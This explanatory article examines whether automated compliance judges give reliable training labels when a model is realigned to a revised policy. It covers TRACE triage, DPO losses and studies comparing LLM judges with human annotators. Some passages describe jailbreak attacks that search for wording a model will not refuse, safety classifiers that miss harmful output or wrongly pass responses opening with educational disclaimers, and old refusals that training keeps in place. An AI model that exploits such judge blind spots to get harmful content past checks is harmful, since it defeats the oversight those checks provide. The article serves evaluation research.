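# How reliable are automated compliance judgements as training labels for policy-based alignment?

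## What a compliance oracle does and how its verdicts become training data

Policy-based alignment is the practice of training a language model to follow a written set of rules about which responses it may and may not give. (Reinforcement-learning researchers also use "policy" to mean a model's own behaviour.) Policies change when legislators pass new laws, companies rethink their products, or rules that looked sensible work badly in practice. After a revision, the developer still has a model that follows the old policy and training examples that people labelled under it. Some alignment methods reuse those examples. An automated checker judges whether each old response complies with the new policy, a program sorts the examples by verdict, and the developer trains the model on the result. The training data then includes the checker's mistakes, with nothing to distinguish them from its correct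 verdicts.

Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *The Realignment Problem*, made such a revision using PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which each prompt comes with two responses and a record of which one annotators preferred. The old policy, printed in the paper's preprint (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025), lists 19 kinds of harm, from national security threats to animal cruelty, and counts a response as compliant if it is safe. The new policy ranks the 19 harms in four tiers and accepts some content in educational, academic, therapeutic, legal or journalistic contexts. It also adds four requirements, including one that a response on a sensitive topic offer constructive alternatives "where possible". The researchers took 20,000 pairs from the dataset, and a person or a machine had to reread each pair.

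One prompt in the preprint illustrates the re-reading. A user describes severe anxiety that disturbs sleep and work, and asks how to start feeling better. The model trained under the old policy declines to assist with mental health and suggests a professional. After retraining, the model offers grounding exercises, suggests talking to friends and family, and points to a professional and a crisis line. Suppose the old data contain a pair for this prompt in which a refusal is preferred to practical advice. The new policy permits therapeutically framed advice, so suitable advice now passes. It is harder to tell whether the refusal fails. Permission to give advice does not forbid declining, so the most likely ground for calling the refusal a violation is the clause about constructive alternatives. Careful readers could disagree about whether a referral to a professional satisfies that clause,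 and their answer decides whether the pair teaches the model to change its behaviour or keep it.

The usual remedy is to pay people to settle thousands of such questions. The abstract of *The Realignment Problem* lists three objections to this: guidelines are ambiguous, annotators' interpretations drift, and consistency falls at scale. The first objection also applies to automated checkers, which have to apply the same ambiguous text.

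Revisions of this kind also happen outside research. On October 29, 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update drops most style rules. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a Reuters report in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), added that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that the company is exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that the rule on controlling and communicating side effects had moved from "root" level, where users cannot override it, to "user" level, where they can. Even working out which old examples such a revision affects takes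 interpretation. An agent that ignored side effects because its user told it to might break the old rule but satisfy the new one. The move might also change no verdicts, as Mowshowitz notes that the AI model Opus found no functional difference.

A compliance oracle is any automated procedure that takes a prompt, a response and a policy and returns "compliant" or "non-compliant". The name comes from computer science, where an oracle is a component that other components use without access to its internal workings, and it does not imply that the answers are right. Most of the oracles in this literature are LLM judges, which are language models that developers prompt or train to apply the policy. The rest are rule-based checkers, which are ordinary code, such as a search for forbidden phrases or a test on a log of an agent's actions. The new PKU-SafeRLHF policy has requirements suited to each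 kind. Code could check, at least crudely, whether a response that makes factual claims gives a source. The policy also requires ethical reasoning that is more than a token acknowledgement, and a phrase search cannot decide whether a response meets that requirement.

### Preference pairs and direct preference optimisation

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses: a winner, which annotators preferred under the old policy, and a loser. The standard way to train on such pairs used to be to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores while keeping it close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), replaces both stages with one loss function computed on the pairs.

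*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Write $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen starting model and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model that best trades reward against distance from the starting model has a known form:

$$p^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the starting model holds the new one back, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The usual statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the chance that annotators prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both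 responses and cancels. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute. With the shorthand

$$\Delta(y_1, y_2) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_1|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_2|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}$$

for the model in training, $p_\theta$, the DPO loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \Delta(y_w, y_l)\big).$$

The loss falls as the model raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with both measured against their values before training. With $\beta = 0.3$, the loss is 0.69 before training, when $\Delta$ is 0. It drops to 0.44 if training moves $\Delta$ to 2, and rises to 1.04 if $\Delta$ goes to −2.

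In this formula, the label only determines which response is the winner and which is the loser. If a checker swaps them by mistake, the formula at the start of training pushes the model in the wrong direction exactly as hard as a correct label would push it in the right one. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so a model can reduce it while both become less likely, as long as the loser's likelihood falls faster.

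### Triage in TRACE

Sen Sharma and colleagues call their method TRACE, for Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation. It starts from a model aligned to the old policy, the preference pairs used to align it, and a new policy. The oracle judges the winner and the loser of each pair separately. In the triage step, a fixed rule then sorts each pair by its two verdicts.

| Verdict on old winner | Verdict on old loser | Training set | What training does |
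|---|---|---|---|
| non-compliant | compliant | Invert | reverses the preference |
| non-compliant | non-compliant | Punish | suppresses both responses |
| compliant | non-compliant | Retain | holds the model to its old behaviour |
| compliant | compliant | Retain | holds the model to its old behaviour |

For an Invert pair the loss is DPO with the responses exchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Invert}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \Delta(y_l, y_w)\big)$$

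The old loser takes the winner's place, and training widens the gap in its favour. (The project's texts label this loss IPO, the name of a different preference method, but the formula they print is DPO's.)

A Punish pair contains nothing worth preferring. TRACE therefore borrows negative preference optimisation (NPO), a technique for making a model unlearn specific outputs, and applies it to both responses:

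$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Punish}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right) - \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Each term shrinks as the model becomes less likely than before to produce the corresponding bad response, and its effect on training fades once that response is rare. The loss contains no target, so it does not specify which responses gain the probability taken from the two bad ones.

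Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that suppression gives the model no positive signal and offer an optional remedy. The oracle or a person writes a corrected response $y_c$ that follows the new policy, and TRACE trains on $-\log \sigma(\beta\, \Delta(y_c, y_w))$, with the correction as winner and the old winner as loser. The old loser is discarded. An LLM oracle may therefore write responses as well as judge them, and in the algorithm the corrected response enters the loss without being judged for compliance. Sen Sharma and colleagues describe human correction as the costly gold standard and warn that a language model may introduce artifacts or leak its own values into the data, but they evaluated the method with corrections written by a language model and no human validation.

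The Retain pairs act as an anchor. Their loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Retain}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)$$

It is zero while the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one, and it grows fastest where the new model abandons continuations that the old model favoured. TRACE computes it along the text of the old winner. No comparison with the loser takes place, so a Retain pair adds no fresh vote for the winner. It only resists change. The full objective adds the Invert and Punish losses, each with a weight that estimates how far the pair moves the model toward the new policy, to the Retain loss times a fixed coefficient. (Anyone implementing the method should follow the 2026 algorithm. The appendix of the preprint prints a Retain condition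 that would also admit every Invert pair.)

The second verdict in each pair guards against an error that Sen Sharma and colleagues call the false dichotomy, which is to assume that the loser must comply with the new policy if the winner breaks it. Judging only the winner would take fewer verdicts but would rely on this assumption. The loser may have lost under the old policy for reasons that still apply under the new one, and reversing such a pair trains the model toward a response that both policies forbid.

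SynthValueBench, an artificial dataset from the same project, illustrates the cases. Sen Sharma and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write two responses to each of 30,000 prompts, a winner that obeys a short old policy and a loser that breaks it. Then they changed the policy. The rules on financial crime and intellectual property stayed the same, so winners on those topics still comply and go to Retain. The old rule on personal attacks required the model to avoid insults, while the new one requires sharp, even confrontational criticism when a user asks for critique. A gentle winner now fails and a harsh loser passes, so the pair goes to Invert. If the loser is hateful, however, both fail. On public health, the model already had to refuse specific medical advice, and now it must also refuse to describe alternative medicines. A winner that refers the user to a doctor but mentions a homeopathic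 remedy now fails, and the loser still fails because it gives medical advice, so the pair goes to Punish. A winner that only refers the user to a doctor goes to Retain.

The oracle therefore cannot sort the data by topic alone and has to read each response. Sen Sharma and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 SynthValueBench pairs by hand, but the preprint gives no error rate from that check.

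The last row of the triage table covers pairs in which the new policy makes both responses acceptable. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain in their conference slides that such a pair carries no new preference signal and goes to Retain. If the oracle labels the old refusal to the anxiety prompt as still compliant, the pair keeps the model refusing, even though the policy was revised to allow something better. A policy that only adds permissions produces no Invert pairs. TRACE can use old pairs to teach a newly permitted kind of helpfulness only where the oracle labels the old refusal a violation, and the PKU-SafeRLHF policy gives little guidance on that beyond the words "where possible".

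The code repository for *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the oracle for PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o gives two verdicts on each of 20,000 pairs, or 40,000 in total. These verdicts sort TRACE's own training data, and the same script also produces the relabelled pairs for "DPO-Gold", the fully retrained model that serves as the upper bound in the comparisons. GPT-4o also scores the finished models on target policy agreement, the share of a trained model's responses that an oracle judges compliant with the new policy. If GPT-4o consistently misreads a clause, the error enters the training data for both TRACE and DPO-Gold, and responses that reflect it would raise the score. The project's human preference study is a partial check, because its annotators compared the models' responses themselves.

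The preprint's notation hides this problem by using one symbol, $\pi_{\text{new}}$, for both the new policy and the procedure that returns the verdicts. Under that convention, every verdict is correct by definition, because the policy means whatever the oracle returns. With separate symbols, one can ask how often the oracle's verdicts differ from what the policy requires.

### PolicyAlign and earlier methods

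Old preference data are not a precondition for policy-based alignment. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, a paper from June 2026, start from the policy text alone. They prompt a strong language model (they give GPT-5.4 as an example) to write harmful instructions that violate the policy. Two copies of the model under training then respond to each instruction. The "teacher" has the policy in its prompt and the "student" does not. A filter keeps the instructions on which the policy changes behaviour most, using the score

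$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_S|x) - \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_T|x),$$

where $\bar{\ell}_\theta$ is the student's average log-probability per token, $y_S$ the student's response and $y_T$ the teacher's. A high score means that the student finds its own answer natural and the policy-guided answer unlikely. In the last step the student writes responses of its own, and training pulls its next-token probabilities toward those the teacher would have given at the same points. The student ends up behaving as if it had the policy in front of it.

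This training loop uses no compliance verdicts. The filter compares likelihoods, and the teacher supplies probabilities. The teacher still interprets the policy, so if it misreads a clause, the student learns the same error, and there is no verdict to audit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that real policies may be long, ambiguous or partly overlapping, while their experiments assume a clear one.

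PolicyAlign uses automated verdicts at evaluation. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a language model built to detect unsafe content, judges whether attacks on the trained model succeeded, and GPT-4o judges whether the model complied with harmless requests that merely look dangerous. By those verdicts, training cut the success rate of attacks in the Fortress benchmark on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 61.0% to 15.4%, while compliance with the harmless requests fell from 94.4% to 88.8%. One of the baselines, by contrast, uses automated judgements in training, rewarding the model with scores from a reward model that has the policy as input. That baseline's average attack success rate over four benchmarks was 7.50%, against 6.95% for PolicyAlign. A fair amount of error in the guard model would not erase the drop from 61.0% to 15.4%, but it might erase the half-point difference between PolicyAlign and this baseline.

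Both designs resemble earlier methods. In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic had a model use written principles to revise its own answers and then to choose between pairs of answers, which produced preference labels. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) built a training reward from a language model's judgements of whether narrow statements about a response were true. Its deliberative alignment (2024) trained models to reason over the text of a safety specification, and another model that could see the specification graded the results.

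### Measuring the oracle's errors

An oracle with two possible answers can make two kinds of error. It can pass a non-compliant response (a false pass) or flag a compliant one (a false flag). The false pass rate, $a$, is the share of non-compliant responses that the oracle passes, and the false flag rate, $b$, is the share of compliant responses that it flags. Because these rates have different denominators, the number of errors of each kind in a dataset also depends on the base rate, which is the true share of non-compliant responses in the dataset.

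Suppose an oracle with $a$ = 15% and $b$ = 5% judges 1,000 responses, of which 200 are truly non-compliant. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Oracle flags | Oracle passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly non-compliant | 170 | 30 (false passes) | 200 |
| Truly compliant | 40 (false flags) | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly non-compliant, here 170 of 210, or 81%. Recall is the share of truly non-compliant responses that the oracle flags, here 170 of 200, or 85%. Recall always equals $1 - a$. The oracle is right on 930 responses, so its accuracy is 93%.

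Now give the same oracle a dataset in which only 20 of 1,000 responses are non-compliant. It flags 17 of them, and it also flags 49 of the 980 compliant ones. Accuracy goes up, to 94.8%. Precision collapses to 17 of 66, or 26%. The general formula, with $p$ for the base rate, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b}.$$

The oracle is as accurate as before, but there are fewer violations to find, so false flags on the large compliant group outnumber the true ones. This affects triage because Invert and Punish both begin with a flag on the old winner. After a small policy change, most old winners still comply, so even a fairly accurate oracle can fill the two conflict sets mostly with pairs that contain no conflict.

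Accuracy also flatters an oracle that does nothing. In the second dataset a program that passes every response would be right 98% of the time. Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement between two raters, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that they would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of flagging:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The program that passes everything scores 0. The example oracle has the same error rates on both datasets but scores 0.79 on the first and 0.38 on the second, so kappa values from datasets with different base rates cannot be compared directly. Cohen's kappa is used for two raters, such as an oracle and a human annotator, and Fleiss' kappa is used for several.

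All of these measures except kappa require true labels. In practice, researchers take these labels from human annotators or from the way they constructed the test, but annotators also disagree about clauses such as "where possible". When an oracle's verdict differs from a human label, either may be wrong, or the policy may not settle the case.

The rates $a$ and $b$ also don't show whether errors are random or systematic, recurring on the same kind of case. The new PKU-SafeRLHF policy, for example, allows certain content in an educational context but warns that the framing must be genuine. One oracle might pass 15% of violations at random, while another catches nearly all violations except those that open with an educational disclaimer, which it always passes. If about 15% of violations open with such a disclaimer, the two oracles have about the same false pass rate. In the first oracle's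 training data, correct labels on similar responses outnumber the wrong ones, but in the second's, the disclaimer consistently appears as a way around the rule.

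## LLM judges checked against human labels

Researchers usually estimate an oracle's error rates by having people label a sample of the responses it has judged and counting the mismatches. Most published checks cover a few hundred benchmark responses, often with a fairly even mix of good and bad ones. In triage, the oracle judges an entire training set, where violations may be rare, so results from a balanced sample can misrepresent how well it performs there.

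### Five passes over a training corpus

*COMPORCA* (Glass and Miron, September 2026) is the closest published case to labelling a training corpus. It labelled all 4,233,923 examples of OpenOrca, a public collection of requests with responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meant for teaching models to follow instructions. The judge was LongCat-2.0, an open-weight language model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It went through the corpus once giving its most likely answer each time, and four more times with random sampling, which allowed its answers to vary. The five passes produced 21 million verdicts and took about 101 hours to run.

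"Compliance" has a different meaning in this project. A response complies if it attempts to fulfil the request, even if the answer is wrong, and fails to comply if it withholds what the user asked for, whatever the reason. Many of the non-compliant responses are innocuous, such as a statement that a passage does not contain the answer to a reading question. Full instructions for a crime count as compliant, and a reply that sends an anxious user to a professional instead of answering counts as non-compliant, though a safety policy might reverse both labels. CompOrca therefore tests whether a judge can apply a written definition, simpler than most policies, to millions of examples.

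Glass labelled 450 rows, 150 from each of three groups, without seeing the judge's votes. A volunteer relabelled 150 of the 450 and gave the same label on 96.7% of them (kappa 0.93).

| Judge's five verdicts | Rows in the corpus | Share of corpus | Rows with a human label | Of these, non-compliant by human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all "compliant" | 4,011,762 | 94.75% | 150 | 4 |
| mixed | 168,157 | 3.97% | 150 | 107 |
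| all "non-compliant" | 54,004 | 1.28% | 150 | 130 |

The judge gave the same verdict all five times on 300 labelled rows, and it agreed with the human label on 276 of them (92.0%). That sample has equal numbers of flagged and passed rows, but in the corpus passed rows outnumber flagged ones 74 to 1. Glass and Miron therefore weighted the two groups by their sizes in the corpus, which raised agreement to 97.2% and lowered kappa from 0.840 to 0.439.

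Both changes follow from the low base rate. At corpus proportions the judge flags 1.3% of the unanimous rows, while the human labels imply that 3.8% are non-compliant. Two raters who flagged at those rates without reading anything would agree on

$$p_e = 0.013 \times 0.038 + 0.987 \times 0.962 = 0.950$$

of the rows. Chance alone thus gives 95.0%, which leaves 5.0 points to gain, and the judge gains 2.2 of them. That ratio is the kappa of 0.44. *CheckerBench* (2026), from October 2026, has the opposite pattern. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made 600 yes-or-no judgements about software-checking tools and their warnings, and it matched the majority of three people on only 92.7%. Since the judge and the people both said yes a little over half the time, chance agreement was 50.6% and kappa came to 0.852.

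The judge was also less stable than its overall agreement suggests. Any two of its five passes gave the same verdict on about 98% of rows, but each pass flagged only 2.7% to 3.2% of the corpus, so disagreement on 2% of rows is large relative to the share flagged. All five passes flagged the same 1.28% of rows. In each pass, 52% to 60% of the flags were therefore missing from at least one of the other four. In about two-thirds of the rows where the passes disagreed, a single pass differed from the rest.

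Keeping only the rows where all five passes gave the same verdict raised agreement with the human labels from 83.3% for a single pass to 92.0%, but only by shrinking the labelled sample from 450 rows to 300. Glass and Miron say that repeated passes do not make the labels better, and a majority vote of the five passes, at 82.4%, was no better than one pass. Most of the discarded rows were non-compliant by human label, including 55.3% of those that only one pass had flagged. If such shares hold across the corpus, the mixed rows contain more than 90,000 non-compliant responses, well above the 54,004 that all five passes flagged. In triage, a unanimity filter would discard much of the material for the Invert and Punish sets.

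Unanimity also leaves in place any mistake that the judge makes every time. Of the 150 labelled rows with five flags, 20 were compliant by human label. Of the 150 that passed five times, 4 were not. The 4 sound negligible, but they represent a group of four million:

$$\frac{4}{150} \times 4{,}011{,}762 \approx 107{,}000 \text{ missed rows.}$$

By the same reasoning, about 46,800 of the judge's 54,004 unanimous flags are correct. Recall on the unanimous rows is then 30%, so the false pass rate $a$ is 70%, while the false flag rate $b$ is only about 0.2%. Glass and Miron report the 30% but warn that four cases are "too few to draw implications from", and they decline to estimate how complete their labels are. Their caution is justified, since the usual 95% interval for 4 in 150 runs from 1.0% to 6.7%, or from about 42,000 missed rows to 267,000. But even 42,000 missed rows would nearly equal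 the number of correct flags, so it would be rash to treat the passed rows as free of non-compliance.

Some of the measured error may come from the judges' instructions. Glass and Miron gave the same prompt to a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which agreed with the human labels on only 50.7% of the 450 rows and found 8.7% of the non-compliant ones. Where it contradicted LongCat-2.0's unanimous flags, the response usually stated that the input did not support an answer. The annotators' codebook counts such a response as non-compliant unless the request itself offered "not enough information" as an option. The judge's prompt covers declining, lacking the capability and deflecting, but not unanswerable questions, so a judge that labels an honest "the passage does not say" as compliant is arguably following the prompt correctly.

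### Responses from models under attack

OpenOrca mostly contains ordinary requests. A developer who trains a model to resist misuse also needs verdicts on responses elicited by manipulative prompts, and these responses are harder to judge. The largest human check of such verdicts is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 audit by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila. They put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods, from asking directly to automated attacks that search for wording the model will not refuse. Two of the attacks use a judge, either to guide the search or to pick the worst of many responses.

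An automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored all the responses, and people then labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful. They assessed whether the model went along with the request, so instructions that would not work in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442, and it attaches the percentages for harmful and harmless responses to the wrong counts.) People found 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags in this set were right.

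The researchers next tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, LlamaGuard-3, JailJudge and a classifier that comes with HarmBench. They balanced the data so that half the responses were harmful for every pairing of model and attack, which left 2,746 responses. Guessing would be right half the time on this data, and the judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

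The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Smaller models' responses were generally slightly harder to judge. Changing the threshold would not have made the judges reliable. JailJudge, for instance, scored a random harmful response from the Llama model above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

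Accuracy also varied between categories of harm, and considerably between individual requests. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which judges did best, average accuracy rose to 70%. A developer who filtered training data this way would get cleaner labels but no coverage of the harder topics.

These errors change conclusions about which attacks work. Researchers normally count an attack as successful on a request if a judge flags at least one of the responses. The audit corrects the success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack. In the paper's leading example, an attack that makes many slightly altered attempts had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one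 false flag over 100 harmless responses is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Similarly, training pipelines that generate many candidates and keep whichever one a judge approves risk keeping a response that the judge wrongly passed.

The judges also made the same mistakes. On some requests, nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label. For three judges, the paper reports accuracy of 51% to 59% overall, but only 17% to 30% on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, the two accuracies would be roughly the same.

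The title overstates what the audit can establish about judges in general. StrongREJECT had already flagged every labelled response as harmful, so the data leave out the plain refusals that any judge would have classified correctly. Accuracy on a full set of responses would be higher. The data also exclude any harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed. All the judges are older, specialised classifiers, one of them built on Llama 2, from 2023. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) found similar over-flagging by classifiers of the same generation. Of 1,435 responses to harmless but sensitive requests, people judged 45 to be harmful, while the automated judges flagged 352. There is good evidence that such classifiers produce poor labels on difficult material, but the audit did not test whether a current general-purpose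 model would do as badly on the same responses.

### Agreement on single clauses

The judges in the Munich audit answered one broad question, but policies usually contain several requirements, and a judge may handle some much better than others. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (April 2026) measured this in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations…*, which studied chatbot responses to users who show signs of psychosis. They worked with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether a response validates a delusion, embellishes it, challenges it, or fails to suggest professional help. They turned published case descriptions into 16 user messages and had four chatbots answer each one. Two people then applied all seven criteria to all 64 responses, making 448 judgements each. Their agreement had a kappa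 of 0.80, and they resolved their disagreements by discussion.

Against the settled labels, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.75, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. Agreement on single criteria ranged from 0.34 for Kimi K2 to 1.00 for Gemini, whose perfect score was on whether a response failed to refer the user to professional help. Agreement was poorest on whether a response embellishes a delusion, which is harder to judge because embellishment is a matter of degree, whereas a response either mentions professional help or doesn't. One Llama model clearly embellished a delusion when it told a user who feared hostile green shadows to put up a barrier, "physical or metaphysical", but a reply that only asks what the shadows look like is harder to classify.

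Each criterion had only 64 responses, so a few changed verdicts would move these figures substantially. The raters also had no clinical training, although clinicians guided them. Still, the spread suggests that one overall error rate is not very useful for a policy with mixed clauses, such as the new PKU-SafeRLHF policy.

In *Compass* (January 2026), Choi, Lee and colleagues tested something closer to everyday policy compliance. They wrote rules for eight imaginary organisations, such as a carmaker whose chatbot may not discuss competitors, and tested chatbots on 5,920 queries. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged whether each response refused and whether it adhered to the policy. A formula then combined the two verdicts, passing a response if it adhered to the policy and either answered a permitted query or refused a forbidden one. One expert labelled the responses in one scenario, a city government,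 using the same guide as the judge. The expert and the judge agreed on refusal in 95.7% of cases, on policy adherence in 89.7%, and on the combined label in 95.4%.

Adherence is the verdict a compliance oracle has to give, and it has the lowest agreement of the three, at 89.7%. Agreement on the combined label is higher because that label can hide disagreements about adherence. If the judge and the expert both find that the chatbot answered a forbidden query, the combined label is a failure regardless of their adherence verdicts. This must have happened often, because the tested chatbots refused only 13% to 40% of the plainly forbidden queries. A developer who wanted training labels from this judge should therefore expect agreement closer to 89.7% than to the combined figure. None of the three percentages separates false passes from false flags.

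The queries are another source of uncertainty. GPT-5-mini also checked whether the trickier queries were actually permitted or forbidden, and experts agreed with about 90% of its decisions in a telecoms scenario.

### Newer judges

Later studies in 2026 tested stronger models, though mostly on small samples. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (August 2026) has the result most directly relevant to TRACE. It uses GPT-5-Nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, as a "policy oracle". On 16,422 responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that TRACE sorts, the model's verdicts matched the human labels 91.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.838. On 11,708 responses from another safety dataset, WildGuardMix, agreement was slightly higher at 93.0%, but kappa was lower at 0.766. These are good results for a small, cheap model, and the samples are far larger than in the other studies.

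The PKU-SafeRLHF labels concern the old policy, however. The judge's rubric combined a baseline test for harmful content with a clause on commitments to assist, which the deployer had added. The people who labelled PKU-SafeRLHF were not applying that clause. Their labels can show that GPT-5-Nano judges harm as they do, but not whether it applies the added clause correctly, which is what a developer cares about after a revision.

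*EUDAIMONIA* (May 2026) tests verdicts on specific written rules. Each of its 90 test items pairs a response with one possible violation, and the judge decides whether the response commits it. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of items (kappa 0.71) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 81.1% (kappa 0.60). Two people labelled each item, and they agreed with each other about as well as the stronger judge agreed with them. *ScopeBench* (November 2026) uses GPT-5.5 to classify responses on cultural norms as appropriate, evasive or harmful. On 200 responses, kappa was 0.72 between GPT-5.5 and the settled human labels, and 0.78 between the two human annotators. GPT-5.5 was most reliable on harmful responses (0.80) and least reliable on evasive ones (0.62).

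*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), which tests whether models help with research misconduct, provides the most informative check of frontier judges. Each scenario has four versions that seek improper help, more or less openly, and one that is harmless. Three people labelled 997 responses, and the paper compares their majority verdicts with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The overall kappas are 0.857 and 0.868 respectively, but the separate figures for each task are safer to use because the overall ones seem to pool two tasks with different labels. GPT-5.5's agreement of 90.8% and kappa of 0.857 imply chance agreement of about 36%, whereas it would be at least 50% if the judge and the human majority used the same two labels at similar rates.

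| Version of the request | All three people agreed | GPT-5.5 matched the majority | Claude Opus 4.7 matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 87.5% (kappa 0.62) | 88.2% (0.59) |
| Overt | 92.5% | 93.0% (0.86) | 95.5% (0.91) |
| Covert | 77.2% | 77.7% (0.55) | 76.6% (0.53) |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 96.5% (0.91) | 97.4% (0.93) |
| Harmless | 98.0% | 99.0% (0.87) | 98.5% (0.79) |

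The judges are excellent on three versions and mediocre on two, and the human labellers had trouble with the same two. Subtlety cannot fully explain this, since the most covert requests were among the easiest to judge. Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote the "covert" and "most overt" requests by hand. An AI model then rewrote them into the other two improper versions, under instructions to make them more action-oriented. In one scenario, a training run has stopped five rounds early. In the covert version, the user asks how to write this up without weakening the paper's story. In the most covert version, the user asks for the missing final row of the results table. A yes-or-no label works for the missing row, which a chatbot either invents or doesn't, but it fits advice on presentation badly because such advice can be honest, dishonest or somewhere in between.

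In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), automated and human labels also disagreed mostly on responses between outright compliance and refusal. The study sorts responses from recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, into several types (which it calls "policies", in a different sense from the one used here). The final labels from its automated pipeline matched those of one human rater on 72 of 105 responses, a kappa of 0.564. They matched on 35 of 38 responses for outright compliance and 18 of 21 for refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 responses that the human called "safe help". The pipeline labelled 15 of those 27 as compliance and 6 as refusals. Many revised policies ask for this kind of response; the PKU-SafeRLHF policy, for example, requires constructive alternatives. A single rater is weak evidence that the pipeline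 was wrong in all 22 cases. But the errors are lopsided enough to be a concern for training, because such labels would blur the distinction that the new policy introduces.

Newer judges can also agree poorly with human raters. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (November 2026), GPT-5.4 graded a chatbot's answers about university policies from 0 to 2. It was more lenient than the human raters on correctness, averaging 1.44 against their 1.24, with a kappa of 0.144. On whether answers kept to the source documents, the averages were almost identical (1.67 for GPT-5.4 and 1.63 for the raters), but kappa was still only 0.400, so the judge and the raters often gave high marks to different answers. Similar averages, such as matching overall violation rates, are therefore poor evidence that individual labels are reliable. The task here was grading quality, though, and compliance verdicts may be easier.

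### What agreement with people can show

All these studies treat a human label as the truth, but people make mistakes. Suppose a judge and an annotator are each right on 95% of responses and their errors are independent. They will agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of responses, so the judge will look worse than it is. Even a perfect judge would score only 95% against this annotator. If both are misled by the same cue, such as a respectable-sounding disclaimer, their shared errors count as agreement and the judge looks better than it is. A developer can't tell from the agreement figure alone which of these has happened.

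In SciIntBench, the three human annotators were unanimous on 77% of responses to covert requests, and GPT-5.5 matched their majority on 78%. From these figures alone, the judge's errors could fall almost entirely on cases where the annotators split, or many could be plain errors on cases that all three found clear. Errors on split cases are much less serious for training, because a wrong label on a case that divides careful readers mostly reflects an unclear policy. Researchers could distinguish the two situations by reporting judge errors separately for unanimous and split cases. Studies with a single annotator, like the COMPASS check, cannot do this.

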